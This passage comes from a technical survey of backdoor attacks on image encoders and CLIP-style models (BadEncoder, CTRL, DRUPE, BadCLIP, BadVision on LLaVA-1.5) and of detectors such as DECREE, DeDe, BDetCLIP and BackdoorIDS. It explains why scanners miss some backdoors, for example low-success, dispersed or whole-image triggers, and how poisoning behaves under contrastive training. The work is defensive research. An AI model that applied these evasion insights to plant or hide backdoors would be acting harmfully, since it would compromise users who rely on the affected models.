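Someone who has only the encoder's weights cannot run any of these searches, which look for poisoned examples in the training data. Running them on substitute images would test those images for poison and reveal little about the encoder.

Access to the pre-training data would not always solve the problem. An attacker who modifies an encoder after training, as in BadEncoder, can add a backdoor even though the original training data is clean. Zhu, Jin and colleagues leave such backdoors to future work. Public datasets can also be incomplete, because many consist of links to images. Huang and colleagues could not get all of CC3M because some links had expired.

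Searching a public dataset can still help other users indirectly. Huang and colleagues noticed that CC3M's outliers included 798 similar images, about 0.03% of the data, with the same caption about a birthday cake. They suspected that these images had accidentally created a backdoor, so they adapted Neural Cleanse to look for a matching trigger in their own CLIP model and in a public OpenCLIP model trained on the larger CC12M dataset. The reconstructed triggers worked on 92.38% and 98.92% of ImageNet test images, respectively.

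The high success rates are not conclusive, because Neural Cleanse can also find strong triggers for classes without a backdoor. Pan and colleagues' theoretical argument doesn't cover this case, since the birthday-cake images are part of the ordinary data. But searching CC3M gave the researchers a specific caption to investigate in a model trained on a different dataset. A user with only the weights could run the same test once someone has published the caption, but before then would have had little reason to choose it from all the captions CLIP can represent.

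## Backdoors that encoder scanners miss

A detector that works without labels has to rely on how backdoors usually behave. DECREE assumes that the trigger is a small patch, that triggered images have nearly identical embeddings, and that the trigger works on almost every image. It may miss a backdoor that breaks any of these assumptions.

### DECREE's known misses

Feng and colleagues also ran DECREE on encoders with backdoors from three attacks outside their main test. DECREE flags an encoder if it scores below 0.1. It narrowly caught the encoder attacked with CorruptEncoder, which poisons the pre-training data and gave a score of about 0.08. It missed the encoders with SSL-Backdoor and CTRL backdoors, which both scored about 0.23.

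A threshold high enough to catch the two backdoors would also have flagged all the clean encoders that Feng and colleagues show as examples, which scored between 0.111 and 0.191.

SSL-Backdoor breaks the assumption that the trigger nearly always works. In this test its trigger worked on fewer than 10% of images, while DECREE expects more than 99%. A simple model shows why the rate matters so much. Suppose the trigger moves a share p of images to a single point in embedding space, and every other pair of images keeps the ordinary similarity of 0.22. The average similarity is then about

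S = p² + 0.22 × (1 − p²),

because p² is the chance that the trigger moves both images in a pair. A trigger that works on 10% of images gives 0.23, one that works on half gives 0.42, and one that works on 90% gives 0.85. To reach the 0.99 that DECREE requires, the trigger would have to work on 99.4% of images.

When a backdoor is weaker, DECREE has to find a pattern stronger than the attacker's own trigger, and stronger patterns are usually larger. The pattern it finds can still be small enough to reveal the backdoor. When Feng and colleagues tested an attacker who knows how DECREE works, encoders with an attack success rate of 93.6% had an average score of 0.084.

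A trigger that works on fewer than 10% of images may pose little threat, since guessing among ten classes would do about as well. But Zheng and colleagues measured success rates of up to 48% for the same attack, and Feng and colleagues report no DECREE score for a version that strong.

Feng and colleagues say DECREE misses CTRL because CTRL's trigger covers the whole image. The size of the mask can't be the whole reason, since a mask with the value 0.05 everywhere would let every pixel change by up to 5% of its range and would score only 0.05. The search may fail to find such a pattern. CTRL may also be too weak for DECREE to detect, since its attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was between 60% and 82% in Zheng and colleagues' tests.

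### Whole-image triggers

Feng and colleagues doubted that whole-image triggers posed much threat to encoders. They tested two that work well on supervised classifiers, WaNet, which warps the picture slightly, and Invisible, which makes a different faint change to each picture. On STL-10, the attack success rates were 10.23% and 10.02%, about chance level, compared with 99.73% for a white square. They argue that the target label provides a strong signal when training a supervised model, whereas an encoder needs an obvious feature such as a patch.

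Later results contradict this. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* reported attack success rates above 97% for a whole-image trigger on encoders trained without text. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) measured success rates of at least 99.6% on CLIP models with a ViT-B/32 image encoder, both for WaNet and for Blended, which overlays noise on the image. The CLIP result is less surprising, because captions that name the target can give the same hint as a label.

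Abdelraheem and colleagues also ran DECREE on ViT-B/32 and the larger ViT-L/14. It reconstructed triggers that were about ten times smaller in backdoored models than in clean ones, even when the attacker's trigger covered the whole image. A whole-image trigger therefore doesn't always defeat DECREE, which only has to find some small pattern that activates the backdoor. These models apparently had one. The result also extends DECREE from ResNets to vision transformers.

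Reverse-engineered triggers also helped Abdelraheem and colleagues remove backdoors. They fine-tuned the suspect model on images with such a trigger, which strengthened the backdoor, and then subtracted the resulting weight changes from the original model. They report that this removed the backdoors and preserved over 90% of clean accuracy. This method would be unlikely to work if the reconstructed triggers were unrelated to the real backdoors.

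*DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024) found that DECREE classified a DRUPE-backdoored encoder as clean, although the trigger worked on 96.3% of images. DRUPE's trigger is a patch, so DECREE probably missed the backdoor because the triggered embeddings are dispersed, which breaks DECREE's remaining assumption.

### How contrastive training changes a backdoor

Li, Pang and colleagues, who introduced CTRL, also studied why defences for classifiers do badly on encoders. In *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023), they put similar backdoors into classifiers trained with labels and into encoders trained with SimCLR, BYOL and MoCo, usually poisoning 1% of the training data.

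A classifier learns the backdoor faster than its ordinary task. The trigger is a simple feature that always appears with the same label, so the loss on poisoned images can fall to almost zero within a few epochs, while the loss on clean images falls slowly. In contrastive training, the two losses fell at about the same rate. The encoder has no label to connect with the trigger, so it also has to learn from the content of the poisoned images.

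In an encoder, the poisoned images also mix with the clean images of the target class, whereas in a classifier they tend to form a separate cluster.

Li and colleagues measured how much poisoned images mix with target-class images by finding the nearest neighbours of 1,000 clean target-class images in a sample with equal numbers of poisoned images and images from each class. In a MoCo encoder trained on CIFAR-100, about 31% of the neighbours were poisoned images, roughly the same share as came from the target class. In supervised classifiers, poisoned images were no more common among the neighbours than images from an unrelated class.

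Too large a patch weakens the backdoor, as does too strong a version of CTRL's trigger, because the encoder needs the picture's content to place poisoned images near the target class. With SimCLR, a 5 × 5 patch had an ASR of 57.0%, but a 10 × 10 patch had only 0.1%. With BYOL and MoCo, the backdoor still worked with a 10 × 10 patch, but a 20 × 20 patch brought the ASR below 1%. This size limit applies to attacks that poison the data. BadEncoder alters the encoder directly, and its 10 × 10 square works on nearly every image.

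Triggered inputs can still form a tight group within the target's region. In a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found that triggered inputs lay much closer to one another than the clean images of any class did. DECREE assumes this kind of clustering. The trigger covered the whole image, as CTRL's does, which suggests that DECREE missed CTRL for some reason other than loose clustering.

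### Defences that depend on separation

Several defences for classifiers look for a difference between poisoned and clean data that contrastive training removes. Li and colleagues tested some of these defences on CIFAR-10, using the same kind of trigger in supervised and contrastive training.

| Defence | What it relies on | Supervised classifier | Contrastive encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Backdoor Learning, isolating 1% of images | The model learns poisoned images sooner | Found 92.8% of poisoned images | Found 2.4% |
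| SCAn, whole-image trigger, 1% false positives | Poisoned images form a separate group | Found 66.5% | Found 28.0% |
| SCAn, patch trigger, 1% false positives | Poisoned images form a separate group | Found 71.8% | Found 63.3% |
| Fine-pruning | The backdoor uses neurons that clean images leave idle | ASR fell to zero after removing about 240 neurons | Needed the removal of almost all neurons |
| Neural Cleanse, whole-image trigger | The target class needs an unusually small mask | Anomaly Index 1.47 | Anomaly Index 0.72 |
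| Neural Cleanse, patch trigger | The target class needs an unusually small mask | Anomaly Index 4.57 | Anomaly Index 1.09 |

Contrastive training doesn't explain all of these failures. With the whole-image trigger, Neural Cleanse's average score was below its detection threshold of 2 even on supervised classifiers, so this trigger can hinder detection without contrastive training. The patch trigger gives a clearer comparison because Neural Cleanse detected it easily in classifiers but missed it in encoders. SCAn's performance, by contrast, dropped far more on the whole-image trigger than on the patch.

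Two other defences also failed on contrastive backdoors. Activation clustering looks for a class whose images split into two groups, but it ranked the real target below other classes even with the labels provided. STRIP checks inputs at run time by blending them with other images, since a trigger should keep the prediction from changing. It detected 1.1% of triggered inputs while flagging 1.0% of clean ones, which is no better than chance.

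Training a classifier on a different dataset from the encoder's did not remove the backdoor either. A CIFAR-10 classifier built on a backdoored encoder, which was trained with SimCLR on CIFAR-100, had 53.3% accuracy, but this fell to 18.1% on images containing the trigger. The classifier assigned most of the triggered images to a single wrong class. This supports the argument that a backdoor remains active, and should in principle be detectable, even when the downstream task lacks the original target class.

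Li and colleagues suggest two alternatives. One relies on the fact that triggered inputs cluster tightly, and uses this to remove poisoned images from the training set before retraining. With one setting, it removed 96.6% of the poisoned images and 10.2% of the clean ones, and the attack success rate after retraining was 13.3%. A less aggressive setting removed 80.1% of the poisoned images and only 0.4% of the clean ones, but the attack success rate was still 43.8%.

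The other alternative can work on an encoder without its training data. It estimates from the weights how strongly each channel, a group of neurons that responds to one feature, can amplify a change in its input. It then removes the channels whose estimate exceeds

μ + u · σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for the layer, and u is a constant. With u = 2.4, the ASR fell to 14.3% and accuracy was 80.4%. The range of suitable values was much narrower than for supervised classifiers, 2.2 to 3.0 instead of 1.8 to 6.5. Li and colleagues choose u from a curve of accuracy on clean images, which needs labelled data for some task, so the complete procedure takes more than the weights.

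### Checking inputs at run time

A user can also leave the encoder unchanged and check each image before relying on the result. *BDetCLIP* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2024) compares this check to a firewall. The check can block the trigger even if a scanner missed the backdoor in the encoder.

Checks on single inputs can't certify an encoder before use. A site that distributes encoders doesn't have pictures with the attacker's trigger, so running the checks on clean pictures may miss a backdoor. An alarm doesn't prove there is a backdoor either, because the checks also flag some clean pictures. The false positive rates below all come from clean pictures passed through backdoored encoders, so they don't show how often the checks would raise an alarm on a clean encoder.

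### Rebuilding the picture from its embedding

DeDe, by Hou and colleagues, trains a decoder to rebuild a picture from its embedding. An embedding leaves out most of the detail, so the decoder also receives a few patches of the original picture. For an ordinary photograph of a cat, the embedding and the patches are consistent, and the rebuilt picture resembles the original. If a trigger has moved the photograph's embedding to the airplane region, the decoder combines an airplane's embedding with patches of cat. It may produce a cat-coloured airplane or something meaningless, neither of which matches the input.

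DeDe measures the mismatch as

error(x) = ‖x − D(f(x), P(M · x))‖²,

where f is the encoder under suspicion, M blanks out most of picture x, P is a small network that encodes the remaining patches, and D is the decoder. DeDe typically hides 90% of each picture during training and 99% during checking, so that the result depends mainly on the embedding. It raises an alarm if the error is more than 1.5 times the average training error.

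The decoder needs unlabelled pictures for training, but they don't have to come from the encoder's own training data. In one example, training on 50,000 pictures took 1 hour and 11 minutes on a single GPU.

Hou and colleagues compared DeDe with ASSET and DECREE on test sets in which half of the pictures contained the trigger. Each cell gives the true positive rate (the percentage of triggered pictures flagged), then the false positive rate (the percentage of clean pictures flagged). "CLIP backdoor" is Carlini and Terzis's attack, and BadCLIP is the version that alters the image encoder.

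| Backdoor | DeDe | DeDe trained on STL-10 | ASSET | DECREE, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 93.1 / 6.9 | 97.2 / 2.8 | 84.9 / 4.0 | 46.4 / 70.6 |
| CTRL | 87.2 / 12.8 | 88.1 / 13.3 | 89.6 / 30.2 | Not applicable |
| DRUPE | 97.6 / 2.4 | 92.1 / 7.9 | 94.7 / 27.6 | 44.7 / 70.6 |
| CLIP backdoor | 100.0 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 0.0 | 30.0 / 0.0 | 30.1 / 54.8 |
| BadCLIP | 85.0 / 14.9 | 72.1 / 27.9 | 99.8 / 49.4 | Not applicable |

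DECREE's figures for detecting triggered pictures are a poor measure of the method, because it judges encoders rather than pictures. As a scanner, it correctly identified the encoders with BadEncoder and the CLIP backdoor. Hou and colleagues adapted it to pictures by measuring how far each picture's pixels differed from DECREE's reconstructed pattern in the same region. The adapted score flagged clean pictures more often than triggered ones. The pattern that reveals a backdoor need not look like the attacker's trigger, so comparing pixels with it is a poor way to find triggered pictures.

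Hou and colleagues also tested ASSET outside its usual setting, which is searching a training set for poisoned samples. But its results were unstable from one epoch to the next, and they reported the best epoch, which a real user could not identify.

DeDe's figures may be optimistic too. Its true and false positive rates sum to almost exactly 100% in nearly every row. This happens when a threshold makes the two kinds of error equally common, or when it flags exactly half of a test set that is half triggered. A user would not know where to set such a threshold, and the 1.5-times rule would be unlikely to produce one so consistently. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, and DeDe's was between 0.912 and 1 when it trained on the usual data, but 0.798 for BadCLIP with STL-10 pictures.

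The CTRL result also required some knowledge of the attack. Hou and colleagues hid less of each picture during training and added random noise images to cover the unusual region where CTRL places its embeddings. Someone checking an unfamiliar encoder would not know to make these changes.

In a test on BadEncoder where only 1% of the pictures contained the trigger, DeDe flagged 92.0% of those pictures and 8.3% of the clean ones. At these rates, 10,000 pictures would produce 92 correct alarms and about 820 false ones. A false alarm about one picture does less harm than one about a whole encoder, since the user can often take another photograph or ask a person to check the picture.

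### Contrasting captions

Niu and colleagues' method, BDetCLIP, uses CLIP's text encoder to check inputs to the model. For each class, GPT-4 writes several accurate descriptions, such as of a goldfish's colour and shape, and one random sentence unrelated to the class. BDetCLIP adds the random sentence to an ordinary caption, such as "A photo of a goldfish."

A clean picture's embedding should respond to the difference between the accurate descriptions and the captions with random text. A triggered picture's embedding depends mostly on the trigger, a pattern of pixels without much meaning, so the change of text should matter less. BDetCLIP adds up the differences over all classes:

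Ω(x) = Σⱼ [ sim(f(x), aⱼ) − sim(f(x), rⱼ) ],

where aⱼ is the average embedding of the descriptions of class j and rⱼ is the embedding of its caption with the random sentence. It flags the picture if Ω is below a threshold. In an invented ten-class case, a clean picture has average similarities of 0.24 and 0.18, which gives Ω = 10 × 0.06 = 0.6. A triggered picture with averages of 0.19 and 0.17 gives 0.2, and a threshold of 0.4 would separate the two.

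Niu and colleagues put triggers in 30% of the test images. On ImageNet, BDetCLIP's average AUROC over four attacks was 0.964 with "ant" as the target class, 0.946 with "banana" and 0.975 with "basketball". The average was 0.959 on a set of food photographs and 0.983 on Caltech101. TeCo, an older method that corrupts each image in many ways and examines the predictions, averaged between 0.881 and 0.945 on ImageNet but only 0.775 on Caltech101.

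BDetCLIP is also fast, because it can compute the caption embeddings once and then needs only one embedding per picture. It checked 50,000 pictures in about 3 minutes, while TeCo took more than 10 hours. BDetCLIP doesn't require access to the model's weights, so it can be used with models offered only as an online service.

The random text has to be short. With "ant" as the target, BDetCLIP's AUROC for Blended triggers fell from 0.887 to 0.644 when the word limit rose from 10 to 30. Longer random text reduces the class name's influence, so changing the text alters the similarity score even for a triggered picture.

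BadCLIP was much harder for BDetCLIP to detect, with an AUROC of 0.694. STRIP did better on it, at 0.794, although it was usually the weakest method in the comparison. After Niu and colleagues fine-tuned the model with CleanCLIP, an existing repair method, BDetCLIP reached 0.909. The repair hardly worked, since the trigger still succeeded on 90.2% of pictures, but it made the triggered pictures easier to detect.

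BDetCLIP requires a list of classes. A zero-shot user already has one, but has to write new descriptions whenever the list changes. BDetCLIP also needs a matching text encoder, so it can't check an encoder trained on images alone.

### Results on larger encoders

Most of these methods were first tested on small networks or on CLIP models with a ResNet image encoder. BDetCLIP also worked well on CLIP with ViT-B/32, with an average AUROC of 0.942 for the "ant" target. DeDe did much worse in a re-test by *BackdoorIDS*, which also proposes its own check.

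BackdoorIDS divides a picture into 256 patches and covers them one at a time in random order until three-quarters are covered, computing an embedding at each step. A clean picture's embedding should change gradually. A triggered picture's embedding should barely change while the trigger still works, then jump once too much of the trigger is covered. BackdoorIDS groups the embeddings with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, and flags the picture if it finds more than one group. It sets the maximum distance within a group based on how much the first five embeddings differ, so it needs no other pictures.

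In the test, 5% of the pictures contained the trigger. The middle columns show true and false positive rates in percent. The last column shows accuracy on clean pictures, first without BackdoorIDS and then with it, counting every flagged picture as an error.

| Encoder | Backdoor | DeDe | BackdoorIDS | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | BadEncoder | 89.0 / 18.5 | 95.8 / 17.4 | 79.1 → 65.7 |
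| ResNet-34 | DRUPE | 69.9 / 20.9 | 82.8 / 19.2 | 75.0 → 56.0 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | BadCLIP | 70.2 / 25.3 | 93.1 / 28.4 | 57.5 → 42.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | BadCLIP | 55.1 / 28.0 | 95.8 / 25.8 | 61.4 → 46.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (CLIP ViT-L) | BadVision | 7.0 / 29.7 | 97.0 / 23.8 | Not measured |

LLaVA-1.5 combines a CLIP image encoder with a language model that can describe pictures. In tests on this model, DeDe flagged only 7% of triggered inputs but nearly 30% of clean ones. *BackdoorIDS* attributes this to the difficulty of rebuilding complex photographs. That could explain the false alarms, but not why DeDe flagged triggered inputs less often than clean ones.

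The comparison puts DeDe at some disadvantage, because the test assumed no access to the original data and DeDe had to train on STL-10 instead. For BadCLIP on the ResNet-50 model, the result of 70.2 / 25.3 is close to the 72.1 / 27.9 that Hou and colleagues reported for DeDe with STL-10 on a different CLIP model. For DRUPE, however, the true positive rate fell from 92.1% to 69.9% on an encoder that was still small, so encoder size isn't the only problem.

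BackdoorIDS kept its detection rate on the larger encoders but flagged between 17% and 28% of clean pictures. In the DRUPE test, 2,138 of its 2,661 alarms were for clean pictures. It missed 109 triggered pictures, but the trigger had worked on only about half of those. The paper reports that, with other settings, BackdoorIDS can bring false alarms close to zero and still detect more triggered pictures than earlier methods. A check takes about 0.2 seconds per picture on the CLIP models and 3.2 seconds on LLaVA-1.5, which needs almost 10 seconds to produce an answer.
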